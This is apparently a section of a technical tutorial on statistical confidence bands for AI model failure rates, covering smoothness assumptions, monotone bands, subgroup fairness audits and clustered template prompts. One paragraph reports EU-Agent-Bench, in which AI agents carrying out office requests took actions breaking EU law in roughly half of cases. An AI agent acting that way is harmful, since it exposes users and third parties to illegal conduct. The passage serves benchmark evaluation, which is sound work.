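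Let n be the number of draws and M the number of distinct inputs that account for most of the probability. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (Lee and Barber, 2021) shows that intervals can shrink towards zero width only if M is small compared with n². The square arises because the evaluator learns from pairs of draws that happen to be the same input. Among 6,000 draws there are about 18 million pairs. If a maths template has 100,000 equally likely versions, about 180 of those pairs will be repeats. With a trillion equally likely prompts, there would almost certainly be none.

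Lee and Barber use the repeats to estimate how far a fitted model is from the truth on average, and widen its predictions by the same amount everywhere. They show that neither knowing the exact distribution of prompts nor knowing that every outcome is a pass or a fail would lower the minimum width. Their intervals can work even if the test misses most possible inputs. But the intervals are right only on average over inputs, so an evaluator cannot invert them to get regions that are right everywhere.

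### Honest bands cannot learn how smooth the function is

An evaluator who assumes that the failure rate function is smooth, but does not know L, may want to estimate the smoothness from the data and use a narrow band if the function looks smooth.

Statisticians call a band honest if its coverage holds uniformly over every function in the class considered possible. Hoffmann and Nickl (2011), in *On Adaptive Inference and Confidence Bands*, define this for large samples:

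lim inf (as n → ∞) of min over μ of P( L(x) ≤ μ(x) ≤ U(x) for every x ) ≥ 0.95

(L(x) is again the band's lower curve, and the minimum is strictly an infimum.) Taking the minimum over μ first means that one sample size is large enough for all functions in the class. A band that is not honest may also eventually reach 95% coverage for each function, but the number of prompts it needs depends on the unknown function, so the evaluator cannot know whether 6,000 prompts are enough.

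In 1997, Mark Low proved that if a class of probability densities includes rough ones, honest intervals for the density at one point must on average be about as wide as the rough ones require, even when the true density is very smooth. Genovese and Wasserman extended the result to bands for regression, including classes defined by the Lipschitz condition. Up to constants or logarithmic factors, the evaluator can do no better than a band whose width is fixed before the test and whose position is set by the data.

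Suppose the true failure rate is 10% at every difficulty, but the evaluator allows for L = 2. The class then includes a function that is 10% everywhere except for a triangular bump 5 percentage points high and 0.05 wide. If the 6,000 prompts are spread evenly over the scale, about 300 fall within the bump. They would produce 37.5 failures on average instead of 30, but the count's standard deviation is about 5, and the bump could be in any of 20 separate places. The data therefore cannot reliably show whether there is a bump, so an honest band must be wide enough to include one.

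The same obstacle does not apply to estimation, because some estimators, as Hoffmann and Nickl note, are automatically more accurate when the function is smoother. An evaluator who uses one may estimate the failure rate very accurately without being able to prove it. Cross-validation, which chooses the amount of smoothing by testing predictions on held-out data, therefore cannot replace an outside limit on L. Genovese and Wasserman describe the band widths that result from such limits as "essentially arbitrary" because they find the limits so hard to check.

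Honest bands can adapt if the evaluator rules out some functions in advance. Hoffmann and Nickl consider a smooth class inside a rougher one and prove that adaptation is possible exactly when the rough functions closest to the smooth class are removed. These are, roughly, the functions that no test could reliably tell apart from a smooth one. Their theorem concerns densities, and *Adaptive confidence bands in the nonparametric fixed design regression model* (2012) gives a counterpart for regression. In the example, the evaluator would have to assume that the failure rate has no bumps too small to detect.

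Bull (2011), in *Honest adaptive confidence bands and self-similar functions*, instead assumes that a function is about as rough at small scales as at large ones. Roughness at large scales can then be estimated from the data and used to infer roughness at scales too fine to observe. Bull proves that a condition of this kind is necessary for adapting to a continuous range of smoothness levels, and that most functions, in a mathematical sense, satisfy it. However, the condition has parameters that must be chosen, which Bull says could come from expert knowledge or from convention, like the 95% confidence level. The assumption would also be risky for AI models, because a failure rate that is flat except for one narrow spike is much rougher at small scales than at large ones.

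Patschkowski and Rohde (2016), in *Locally Adaptive Confidence Bands*, use a related condition to build bands that are wide only near rough places. For a density with a sharp peak and straight sides, their band is narrow along the sides, whereas earlier adaptive bands were as wide everywhere as they had to be at the peak. Their method could suit a failure rate with one steep rise, although they too prove their results for densities and must exclude some functions.

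Genovese and Wasserman relax the goal instead. Their band has to contain either the true function or a simplified version without its isolated spikes. This is reasonable for someone interested in the overall shape of a curve, but an evaluator looking for narrow failures would lose the spikes, which matter most.

### Do failure rates change smoothly in practice?

The study of maths templates by Kim and colleagues gives the clearest evidence of spikes. Besides the juggling and coffee problems, it includes a template on which 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures came from versions with an area of 35. The model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong. If a parameter has 20 equally likely values and one of them accounts for 81% of failures, the failure rate at that value is 81 times the average at the other 19, and a smooth curve through the neighbouring values would miss the spike.

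Other failures were more spread out. For each parameter, Kim and colleagues measured how far the distribution of failures over its values was from an even spread, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (the greatest possible difference). For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the largest distance for any parameter was 0.98 on the template with the area of 35, but 0.21 on another template, where the model failed 2.59% of the time. Spikes may be less pronounced in larger models, on other tasks and without majority voting.

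Small changes in wording can also have large effects. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested language models as content moderators. With the original instructions, Gemma-2-9B wrongly flagged 26% of the harmless items in an ethics benchmark and missed 6% of the harmful ones. Swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" lowered false alarms to 4% and raised misses to 46%. Rewording the instructions changed these two rates by at most four points, but it cut Llama-3.1-8B's false alarms on another benchmark from 97% to 49%.

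Changes to the questions themselves usually have smaller average effects. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), rewording multiple-choice science questions reduced the accuracy of two 7-billion-parameter models by 6 to 10 points. Some wrong answers also became right, so the share of answers that changed was larger than the drop in accuracy. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that typing errors and changes in spacing reduced accuracy by several points even in the largest models it tested, and that commercial frontier models were similarly susceptible. Paraphrases written by a language model reduced accuracy less and sometimes raised it.

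Average effects can hide large differences between tasks. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) rewrote instructions in 26 ways, such as changing the vocabulary or the sentence structure. Even the most helpful types of change had median gains of only about 1%. But changes to word forms improved performance on one task by 26.0%. On summarization, they improved the larger Command R+ by 23.6% but made LLaMA 3 8B 16.4% worse. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) reviews earlier studies that also found large performance shifts from seemingly harmless changes, including changes to the numbers in maths problems.

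Some evidence suggests that language models respond smoothly to their inputs. *Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026) slightly altered the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent text inside a model) of 100 prompts. A score based on the probabilities of the model's continuations changed gradually with its next-token probabilities. However, the experiment did not measure failures or change the wording of any prompt.

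Smooth outputs can cause the failure rate to jump. *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models tend to give the same answer to nearly identical prompts, even when the correct answers differ. One of its tests asks whether a short Python program compiles, then changes a single token so that the correct answer reverses. A model that answers "yes" to both versions has a failure rate of 0% on the one that compiles and 100% on the one that doesn't.

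Smoothness also depends on how the evaluator measures the distance between prompts. *Imbuing Large Language Models with Bidirectional Logic for Robust Chain Repair* (2026) acknowledges that one token can make a correct answer wrong in programming or formal mathematics. It therefore assumes that its correctness score is smooth over embeddings rather than tokens. An evaluator could make the same assumption about failure rates, but two programs with almost the same embedding may still need opposite answers.

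Most of these results are evidence against smoothness from one prompt to the next. The average failure rate at a given length or difficulty may vary much more smoothly, because the effects of individual prompts and wordings partly cancel out, but the spikes at 2/7 and 35 show that this isn't guaranteed. None of these studies gives a value of L that an evaluator could safely use.

### Stating the limit and varying it

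An evaluator can still publish a band for a stated L and show how the conclusions change as L changes. The table starts from the exact intervals for the six bins and adds a bias of up to L/6 at each end. The last column drops L and assumes only that the failure rate never falls as difficulty rises.

| Bin | Average in the bin | Every difficulty, L = 0.5 | Every difficulty, L = 2 | Every difficulty, μ never falls |
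|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0% to 3.5% | 0% to 11.8% | 0% to 36.8% | 0% to 7.1% |
| B | 3.4% to 7.1% | 0% to 15.4% | 0% to 40.4% | 1.0% to 11.6% |
| C | 6.8% to 11.6% | 0% to 19.9% | 0% to 44.9% | 3.4% to 17.1% |
| D | 11.2% to 17.1% | 2.9% to 25.4% | 0% to 50.4% | 6.8% to 25.6% |
| E | 18.6% to 25.6% | 10.3% to 33.9% | 0% to 58.9% | 11.2% to 39.1% |
| F | 31.1% to 39.1% | 22.8% to 47.4% | 0% to 72.4% | 18.6% to 100% |

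For L = 0.5 and a threshold of 10%, the inner region contains every difficulty in E and F, but the evaluator cannot clear any difficulty, even in A. For L = 2, every difficulty is undecided.

Reporting the largest L at which each verdict holds is more informative. The verdict that the model fails at least 10% of the time at every difficulty in F holds up to L = 1.27, and the same verdict for E holds up to L = 0.52. The evaluator can clear all of A if L is below 0.39. Readers can compare these limits with their own view of how quickly failure rates change.

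Trying many values of L does not raise the 5% chance of error. Whenever the band for the six averages is right, the widened band is right for every L at least as large as the true limit. The evaluator can therefore publish results for the whole range of L, and readers can choose a value after seeing them.

The data can rule out values of L that are too small. If the intervals are right, C's average is at most 11.6% and F's is at least 31.1%. No two difficulties in these bins are more than 2/3 apart, so L must be at least 0.29. The evaluator could use smoothness to conclude that every difficulty in D is above 10% only if L were at most 0.07, so that conclusion is ruled out. But no amount of data can show that L is small enough, since there may be a narrow spike between the tested prompts.

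### Assuming that the failure rate only rises

The last column of the table assumes monotonicity, meaning that μ never falls as difficulty rises. Every prompt in C is then at least as likely to fail as the average prompt in B, and at most as likely as the average prompt in D. The lower end for C is therefore B's lower end, 3.4%, and the upper end is D's, 17.1%. This band does not require L, holds for every threshold, and can clear all of A at 10%, unlike the band for L = 0.5.

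Monotone functions are an exception to Low's result because they cannot have narrow bumps. *Optimal Confidence Bands for Shape-restricted Regression in Multidimensions* (2024) constructs bands that automatically become narrower when the function is smoother, at the best possible rate for its smoothness. *Adaptive confidence bands for a continuous treatment effect curve under shape constraints* (2026) does something similar for the effect of different doses of a treatment. Where the curve is flat, the width of its band is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, like that of a confidence interval for a single average.

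If the evaluator fixed the threshold in advance, isotonic selection can give a larger inner region. *Isotonic subgroup selection* (Müller, Reeve and colleagues, 2023) tests at each observed input x whether μ(x) is below the threshold c. If it is, every easier input must also have a failure rate below c. The method goes through the easier inputs from nearest to farthest, adding for each the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 for a pass) minus c to a running total. If μ(x) is below c, this total tends to fall, so a high total at any step is evidence that μ(x) is at least c.

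With one feature, the method starts at the hardest input and works downwards, testing each input at the full 5% level and stopping at the first one that does not pass. The inner region contains every input at least as hard as the last one that passed. Testing many inputs needs no further correction, because the method can make a mistake only if it wrongly passes the first input whose rate is below c. With several features, the order is less obvious, so Müller and colleagues need a more complicated procedure.

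Isotonic selection's guarantee holds for any number of prompts and requires no choice of smoothing. In Müller and colleagues' simulations with 14 functions, the method generally detected more of the true region than the alternatives. Inverting a band tends to detect less when the threshold is fixed, for the same reason as with Sommerfeld and colleagues' regions. But isotonic selection gives no outer region, and its guarantee does not cover a threshold chosen after the test.

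Monotonicity is plausible for some features, such as the number of steps in a calculation, but often doubtful. In the juggling problem, the failure rate peaks when 2/7 of the balls are blue, so it doesn't always rise with the fraction of blue balls. The evaluator can reject the assumption if an easier bin's whole interval lies above a harder bin's. This test cannot detect a narrow spike inside a bin, however, and such a spike may make the regions wrong.

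### Allowing for jumps

Failure rates may also jump at certain points, for example when a conversation becomes too long for a model's memory. An evaluator who knows where the jumps are can still use the bands for a stated L by putting bin edges at those points, because the calculation applies the limit only within each bin. A jump at an unknown point inside a bin can make the band wrong.

Maullin-Sapey and Telschow extend the theory of regions for one preset threshold to errors that can jump in value between neighboring points. They mention disease maps, where social and economic conditions can change abruptly at provincial borders. An evaluator who fits separate curves to short and long conversations would have such errors.

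Their method still needs to borrow information across inputs, however. It assumes that, in large samples, the estimate at each input is centred on the true failure rate, with an approximately normal error. An estimate that averages over an unnoticed jump in the failure rate violates this assumption. The theory allows jumps in the estimation error, but it does not protect against a spike in the failure rate that the test has missed.

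### Making averages the target

The remaining option is to make claims about averages only, as the cell bands do. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe this as changing the target.

They also describe a blurred target, which avoids sharp edges between bins. It is a weighted average of failure rates around x, where the weight H(x, X) is larger for inputs X that are more similar to x:

μ̃(x) = E[ μ(X) · H(x, X) ] / E[ H(x, X) ]

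Suppose the evaluator cares about prompts of about 412 words. The weight could be 1 at 412 words and fall linearly to 0 at 362 and 462 words. The evaluator keeps each tested prompt with probability equal to its weight, so a 437-word prompt has a 50% chance of being kept. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the kept prompts then gives a valid interval for the blurred failure rate. To get a band for several lengths, the evaluator lists them in advance and divides the 5% among them.

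Neither kind of average measures how failures are distributed among the inputs it covers. Users who mostly send prompts from a small group that always fails would see far more failures than other users. If the evaluator suspects a particular family of prompts, the most reliable solution is to make it a separate cell and sample from it directly. If the model always fails on that family, even ten prompts from it would produce ten failures.

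## Failure rates over groups of inputs

An evaluator who suspects that the model fails too often on one family of prompts can test that family as a separate cell. Often the evaluator suspects many overlapping groups, such as medical questions, questions in Spanish, and long conversations in Spanish about medicine. Each group G has an average failure rate μ(G), the probability that the model fails on a prompt drawn at random from G. The evaluator can estimate μ(G) from the tested prompts in G, without assuming that the model fails at similar rates on similar prompts.

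The number of groups grows fast as attributes combine. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) count 2,592 groups in an example with three two-valued attributes, one three-valued attribute, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. Most would contain very few examples in any test set. Evaluators also tend to look at the extremes. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for comparing a model's performance across groups, chooses which groups to display by the size and p-value of their performance differences. Pointwise intervals are not enough when groups are selected this way.

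If the list of groups is fixed in advance, the evaluator can compute an exact interval for each group and divide the allowed 5% error probability among them, even if the groups overlap. Under the normal approximation, 58 groups need a multiplier of 3.33 and 1,275 groups need 4.11, compared with 1.96 for one. These intervals are wider than necessary when groups share most of their prompts, because the groups' errors nearly coincide. *ATHOS* (2026), which deals with subgroups in medical trials, measures the correlation between two groups' errors as the number of shared members divided by the geometric mean of the group sizes. This correlation is 0.71 for a group of 1,000 prompts inside a group of 2,000. It averages only 0.27 in the trial that *ATHOS* examines, so accounting for overlap would probably narrow the intervals only slightly there.

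### Why small groups break the bootstrap

Cherian and Candès (2024), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use a bootstrap that takes the overlap into account. They define the disparity of a group as

ε(G) = E[ L | G ] − θ,

where L is the outcome, for example 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and θ is a target, such as the model's overall failure rate. If θ is zero, the disparity is simply μ(G), so bounds on it form a band over groups.

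Bootstrapping the largest error over all groups does not give a valid margin, because estimates for very small groups stay noisy however large the whole test is. A group with one tested prompt has an observed rate of 0% or 100%, and the bootstrap estimates its error as zero, as it does after a perfect score. Even a correct margin would be the same for every group, and one wide enough for the smallest groups would be useless for the large ones.

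Cherian and Candès first multiply each group's error by the square of the group's share of the data (one factor is the true share and the other the observed share). This shrinks the erratic errors of small groups, and the bootstrap can then estimate the largest scaled error, t. Undoing the scaling gives a lower bound of

ε̂(G) − t / p²,

where ε̂(G) is the observed disparity and p is the group's observed share. The bound is valid but hardly usable. A group with 10% of the prompts gets a margin 100 times as wide as that of the whole test set, although its sampling error is only about 3.2 times as large.

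They therefore divide the scaled error by a further factor before taking the largest:

s(G) = max(p, p₀)^(3/2) × σ

The lower bound becomes ε̂(G) − t · s(G) / p², with a newly bootstrapped t. For groups with a share of at least p₀ (set at 1%), the powers of p combine so that the margin is proportional to σ/√p, as for an ordinary confidence interval. Below 1%, halving a group's size makes its margin four times as wide. The change also makes the margin somewhat wider for the very largest groups.

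The quantity σ combines the group's own standard deviation with that of the whole data set. With the recommended setting, a group with 10% of the prompts gets 91% of its σ from the whole data set. This keeps σ above zero for a group with no failures, but gives a group that rarely fails almost the same margin as an equally large group that often fails. Exact intervals are therefore the better choice for a short list of groups with rare failures.

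The resulting lower bounds hold for all groups at once with a probability that converges to exactly 95% as the data grow. The theorem requires a bounded outcome and a collection of groups with finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs from which the collection can pick out every possible subset. Ranges of prompt length have VC dimension 2, because no range can include the shortest and longest of three lengths without the middle one. The theorem also allows each single prompt to be a group, but the margin for a prompt tested once would be far wider than 100 percentage points, consistent with the impossibility results for single inputs.

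In Cherian and Candès's simulations with a target of 90%, the rescaled bounds had coverage between 81% and 88.5% for samples of 100 to 800, though Cherian and Candès describe the gap between stated and actual coverage as minimal even in small samples. With samples of 1,600, coverage was 88% in one setting and 91% in the other. Each figure comes from 200 runs and has a standard error of two to three percentage points.

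### Inner and outer collections of groups

For two-sided intervals, Cherian and Candès bootstrap the absolute value of the scaled error. The evaluator can invert these intervals as before, with groups in place of inputs, to get an inner and an outer collection of groups for every threshold at once. Cherian and Candès note that their bounds do not require choosing a threshold in advance.

Their first application is to prediction intervals that should contain the true outcome 90% of the time on average. Such intervals could still do much worse on some ranges of the input. They used simulated data with one input between 0 and 5 and considered every range with endpoints at multiples of 0.1, which makes 1,275 overlapping groups. With 4,000 data points, they could say with 95% confidence that the intervals contain the true outcome at least 80.2% of the time on every range of length 1 and at least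 83.0% of the time on every range of length 2. The number of data points is from an earlier version of the paper, Cherian and Candès (2023).

If a failure is an interval that misses the true outcome, these bounds put the failure rate at no more than 19.8% on every range of length 1 and 17.0% on every range of length 2. An auditor can therefore clear all ranges of either length at a threshold of 20%, and all ranges of length 2 at a threshold of 18%.

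Such gaps also occur in real data. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) examined predictions of the progression of Alzheimer's disease. Overall coverage matched the stated level, but coverage for the highest-risk subgroup was below it in 57 of 68 combinations of subgroup, model and level. Among patients with high scores on a dementia scale, 90% intervals contained the outcome 83% of the time.

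Choosing the threshold after seeing the data seems to sacrifice little power here. Cherian and Candès also offer a yes-or-no certificate for one tolerance fixed in advance. In a simulation with 1,600 data points, the certificate identified 70.9% of the ranges whose true error was below the tolerance, compared with 74.3% for the rescaled bounds. The comparison somewhat favors the bounds, because the certificate does not use the rescaling and the bounds had slightly too little coverage.

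### Flagging groups in the COMPAS data

The second application is to COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Cherian and Candès used data on 6,781 people obtained by the news organisation ProPublica, and formed 58 groups by combining race, sex and age. They looked for groups with a false positive rate more than five percentage points above average. This rate is the share of people labelled high-risk among those who did not reoffend within two years.

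They consider a false flag less harmful than a false certificate, so when flagging groups they control the false discovery rate, here at 10%. They compute a p-value for each group, testing the hypothesis that its disparity is at most the tolerance, and use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to choose which groups to flag. The method flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25. It traced the higher false positive rate among African-American defendants to the younger ones.

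The proof covers overlapping groups when the outcome is binary and the target is known, because the p-values then have the positive dependence that the procedure needs. But overlap makes the 10% harder to interpret. In a second audit, Cherian and Candès looked for groups in which a high-risk label was correct at least five percentage points less often. They flagged women, women under 25 and Caucasian women under 25. Each group contains the next, so the three flags may reflect one problem. If one real problem produces nine flags, one false flag for an unrelated group makes up only a tenth of the list.

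### Can the tolerance be chosen after the audit?

Cherian and Candès prove their 10% limit only for a tolerance specified in advance, because their p-values depend on the tolerance. The p-values in the method for brain images also depend on it.

A stricter version of the procedure allows the auditor to choose the tolerance after seeing the data. Suppose there are m groups and the auditor runs the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at level α. For each group, let q be its p-value when the tolerance equals its true disparity. In large samples, the probability that q is below u is about u, for any u between 0 and 1.

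1. A flag is false if the group's true disparity is at most the tolerance. Raising the tolerance raises the p-value, so the group's actual p-value is then at least q.
2. If the procedure flags k groups, each has a p-value of at most kα/m. A falsely flagged group therefore has q ≤ kα/m, and it adds 1/k to the false share of the list.
3. Whatever the tolerance, the group adds at most 1/k for the smallest k with q ≤ kα/m. The expected value of this is at most (α/m)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m).
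4. Summing over all m groups gives an expected false share of at most α(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m).

For 58 groups, the sum in brackets is 4.65. An auditor who runs the procedure at 2.15% can choose any tolerance afterwards and expect at most 10% of the flags to be false, however the groups overlap. Without this correction, the same argument gives a limit of 46%. That limit is a worst case, and the true share of false flags is probably much closer to 10%.

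### Empirical likelihood instead of the bootstrap

*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests possible values of a group's failure rate without resampling. To test whether the rate could be 12%, the method reweights the tested prompts so that the weighted failure rate is 12%, keeping the weights as equal as possible. The more unequal the weights have to be, the less plausible the rate is.

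Kind D had 140 failures in 1,000 prompts. To get a failure rate of 12%, each failure's weight has to fall from 0.1% to 0.086%, and each pass's weight has to rise to 0.102%. The test statistic, −2 times the sum of ln(1,000 × weight) over all prompts, is then 3.62. The 95% cutoff from the chi-squared distribution is 3.84, so 12% lies just inside the pointwise interval. For m groups, the method tests all m rates together and uses a chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom. A faster variant uses squared differences between the weights to measure how unequal they are, which gives a formula and avoids solving an equation numerically.

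Tang and colleagues compared both variants with the bootstrap in simulations with 2 to 10 groups and samples of 2,000 to 8,000. They ran each setting 2,000 times, with a target of 95%.

| Method | Coverage | Computing time, 10 groups, samples of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 89.4% to 93.3% | 50 minutes |
| Empirical likelihood | 93.7% to 95.5% | 28 minutes |
| Fast variant | 91.0% to 95.2% | 2 seconds |

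The improvement in coverage is real, but it was tested only on groups that did not overlap, and only against the first version of Cherian and Candès's bootstrap, which lacks the rescaling. With 10 groups and samples of 2,000, the fast variant had lower coverage than the bootstrap.

Empirical likelihood gives a confidence region for combinations of all m rates, rather than an interval for each group. An evaluator could take the lowest and highest rate in the region for each group, which would give a valid but wide band. For six separate groups, the multiplier would be 3.55, compared with 2.64 for six intervals that share the 5%. For 58 separate groups, it would be 8.8 instead of 3.3. If every result in a group is a pass, the method has only passes to reweight, so the group's interval runs from 0% to 0%, as with the simple bootstrap. Empirical likelihood is better suited to graded outcomes,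 such as harm scores, than to pass/fail results.

Tang and colleagues also state that the chi-squared distribution still applies when the target is an estimate, such as the observed average, but this cannot be true in general. If the group is the whole population and the target is its observed average, the estimated disparity and the test statistic are always zero. In their COMPAS analysis, they find with 95% confidence that a high-risk label is correct 1.8 to 5.8 percentage points more often for African-American than for Caucasian defendants. That interval is about as narrow as it would be if the rate for Caucasian defendants were known exactly. Allowing for sampling error in that rate would roughly double the interval's width and bring its lower end down to about zero. Thresholds such as 10% are not estimates, so they do not raise this problem.

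Their certificate of fairness also needs care, because they issue it when the data do not rule out a disparity of zero in every group, which is easiest to achieve with little data. Himmelreich and colleagues call someone who places the burden of proof this way an optimist, and someone who does the reverse a pessimist. If a group has 3 failures in 10 prompts, an optimist testing at the 5% level whether its failure rate exceeds 10% would let it pass, since a true rate of 10% would produce at least 3 failures 7% of the time. Inner and outer collections would leave the group undecided.

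### A low average can hide a bad subgroup

*Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) gives an example of a system that fails on 15% of the requests in a subgroup that makes up 1% of traffic, and on 2% of all others. Its average failure rate is 2.13%. An audit of 400 random requests has an 85% chance of certifying that the average is below 5%. The certificate would be correct, even though the system's failure rate on the subgroup is three times that limit.

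The audit would include about four requests from the subgroup. deVadoss calculates that an auditor needs 312 requests from the subgroup to have an 80% chance of showing that its failure rate is below 5%, if the true rate is 2%. With random sampling, the whole audit would need 31,200 requests. An auditor who can recognise the subgroup and sample from it directly needs only the 312.

Errors in different subgroups can also offset one another. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) simulated confidence scores that were too high for one subgroup and too low for another. The errors cancelled at each score level, so a test based on the scores alone could not detect them.

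A group's average failure rate limits how many of its prompts can have high failure rates. If the average is at most U, the share of prompts with a failure rate of t or more is at most U/t, since a larger share would push the average above U. The exact band puts kind A's average at no more than 3.5%, so at most 35% of its prompts fail 10% of the time or more, and at most 7% fail half the time or more. If the average is at least L, the share of prompts with a failure rate of t or more is at least (L − t)/(1 − t). Kind F's average is at least 31.1%, so at least 23% of its prompts fail 10% of the time or more. These bounds hold for every t whenever the band is right, but they don't identify which prompts have the high failure rates.

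Some fairness measures handle small groups by multiplying each disparity by the group's share of the population. This lowers the standard for small groups, as Himmelreich and colleagues point out. With a limit of 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population passes even if the model is always wrong about it. Cherian and Candès also multiply by group size, but only to calculate the margin. Their method holds small groups to the same threshold as large ones, but is more likely to leave them undecided.

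### Groups invented after the test

As with separate kinds, the evaluator must not add new groups after seeing the results. Suppose a model fails at random on 10% of all prompts. After the test, the evaluator could define a group of exactly the prompts that failed. The group's observed failure rate is 100%, but on new runs the model would fail on about 10% of those prompts. The collection of all possible sets of prompts always includes such a group, and this collection has infinite VC dimension.

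Evaluators often want to find groups they had not thought of. Cherian and Candès suggest using half of the data to grow a regression tree, which divides the inputs into groups with different observed failure rates, and the other half to test those groups.

### When the mix of prompts changes

Like the overall average, a group's average depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose the evaluator adds to the six kinds a seventh group made up of equal parts B and E. This group has 270 failures in 2,000 prompts, or 13.5%, and its exact interval in a band for all seven groups is 11.5% to 15.7%. At a 10% threshold it belongs to the inner collection, even though B is below the threshold. If users later send four requests of kind B for each one of kind E, the group's average at the observed rates falls to 8.4%, even though the model hasn't changed.

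deVadoss proves a limit on such shifts. The average can change by at most the share of requests that move from one kind to another, multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest failure rates. Here 30% of requests move and the gap is 17 points, which gives 5.1 points, exactly the change from 13.5% to 8.4%.

An evaluator with a band for the separate kinds can compute an interval for the average failure rate of any mix by taking the weighted averages of the kinds' lower and upper ends. With 80% B and 20% E, the exact band for the six kinds gives 6.4% to 10.8%, so the group is undecided at 10%. If the band is right, these intervals are right for every mix at once, so the evaluator can wait for real usage data before choosing the weights. However, they assume that the failure rate within each kind stays the same, which won't be true if users start sending harder prompts of kind B.

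Cherian and Candès extend their bounds to mixes that vary smoothly over an input by replacing group membership with a weight for each input. They then bound the weighted average for every weighting in a large family. In one example with 1,000 data points, they chose weights concentrated on three separate ranges. The prediction intervals' coverage under those weights was at least 84.0%, with 90% confidence that holds for infinitely many weightings at once.

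## Repeated, related and adaptively chosen prompts

The exact intervals for kinds A to F assume that the evaluator drew every prompt independently and fixed the number of prompts in advance. Many evaluators instead run each prompt several times, fill in templates to generate many similar prompts, or decide what to test next after seeing which prompts failed. Repeats and templates make an observed failure rate less precise than it would be with the same number of outputs from independent prompts. Adaptive choice can also bias the rate, and collecting more outputs in the same way doesn't remove the bias.

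### Ten prompts from each template

Suppose the 1,000 prompts of each kind come from 100 randomly drawn templates, with ten prompts per template. The ten prompts form a cluster, a set of test items that share a source and so tend to fail together. The correlation ρ between two outcomes in a cluster is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. Suppose ρ is 0.3 and a model fails on 14% of kind D prompts overall. If it fails on one of these prompts, the probability that it fails on another from the same template is 0.14 + 0.3 × 0.86, or about 40%.

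In a cluster of m prompts, the variance of the total is the sum of m separate variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each ρ times as large as a variance. Compared with independent prompts, the variance of the observed failure rate is therefore larger by the factor

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With ten prompts per template and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 3.7. The 1,000 prompts then have an effective sample size of 1,000/3.7, or about 270 independent prompts.

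The simple band's margin of 5.2 points grows by √3.7, to 10.1 points. This figure is approximate, because Hoeffding's inequality does not justify this scaling for correlated outcomes and because the evaluator would have to estimate ρ. Treating the 100 template averages as the sample avoids both problems. The averages are independent and lie between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies with n = 100 and gives a margin of 16.6 points. The variance factor gives the same margin when ρ = 1, because ten prompts from one template are then no more informative than one.

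| Assumption about templates | Margin | Inner, c = 10% | Undecided, c = 10% | Inner, c = 15% | Undecided, c = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 | 5.2 points | E, F | B, C, D | E, F | D |
| ρ = 0.3 | 10.1 points | E, F | A, B, C, D | F | B, C, D, E |
| Any ρ | 16.6 points | F | A to E | F | A to E |

At a 15% threshold, an evaluator who ignores the templates would clear A, B and C. One who assumes ρ = 0.3 would clear only A, and one who assumes nothing about ρ would clear none of them.

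Intervals suited to each kind's failure rate work better. Under the normal approximation, clustering widens D's interval to 8.4–19.6%, so the evaluator cannot tell whether D's failure rate is above 10% but can still clear A and B.

Writing more prompts from the same templates barely helps, because the effective sample size for each kind can't exceed 100/0.3, or 333, however many prompts are written. Using 200 templates with five prompts each keeps the total at 1,000 but raises the effective sample size to 455.

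When failures are rare, the evaluator can count templates with at least one failure instead of counting failures. The share of such templates is never lower than the failure rate, so an upper limit on that share is also an upper limit on the failure rate. If all 1,000 prompts from 100 templates pass, the exact interval for the templates extends to 5.3%, compared with 0.55% for 1,000 independent prompts.

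### How strong is the correlation in real benchmarks?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought clustered standard errors from the social sciences to language model evaluation. The method needs neither a value for ρ nor clusters of equal size. It starts from the usual squared standard error and adds, for every pair of questions i and j in the same cluster, the product of their deviations from the average score:

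SE² = SE²(usual) + (1/n²) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Each pair appears twice in the sum, once in each order. A pair adds to the variance if its scores are both above or both below the average.

On DROP, a benchmark with many questions about each text passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, about three times the usual standard error of 0.44. On RACE-H, another reading test, the increase was only 10%. MGSM has 250 maths questions, each in ten languages, and clustering raised the standard error by a factor of 1.88. For clusters of ten, this implies a ρ of about 0.28, so the value of 0.3 in the example is realistic.

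Prompts that a language model generates from an original can be much more alike. In *EU-Agent-Bench*, Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents break EU law when carrying out ordinary office requests. They wrote 60 requests and had a language model produce nine variations of each, changing names, numbers and minor wording. They ran each of the 600 requests ten times. For Qwen3 8B, the share of legal actions was 52.7%. The usual 95% interval was 49.5% to 55.9%, and the clustered interval was 44.5% to 60.8%.

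For six of the seven models, clustering made the interval 2.5 to 3 times as wide, so the 600 requests gave only as much precision as about 65 to 100 independent ones. Clusters of ten can make the interval at most about 3.2 times as wide. The benchmark also has six legal categories with ten original requests each. For a band over these categories, the bound that works for any ρ would have a margin of 52 points, which is too wide to be useful.

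Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few clusters. Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered tests with 3 to 100 questions and found that, in small samples, the usual and clustered intervals both fell short of their stated coverage, while intervals from a Bayesian model of the clusters reached it. The simulation favoured the Bayesian model because it drew failure rates and cluster strengths from the same distributions that the model assumed. The results still give good reason to distrust a clustered standard error based on ten templates.

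### Resampling whole templates

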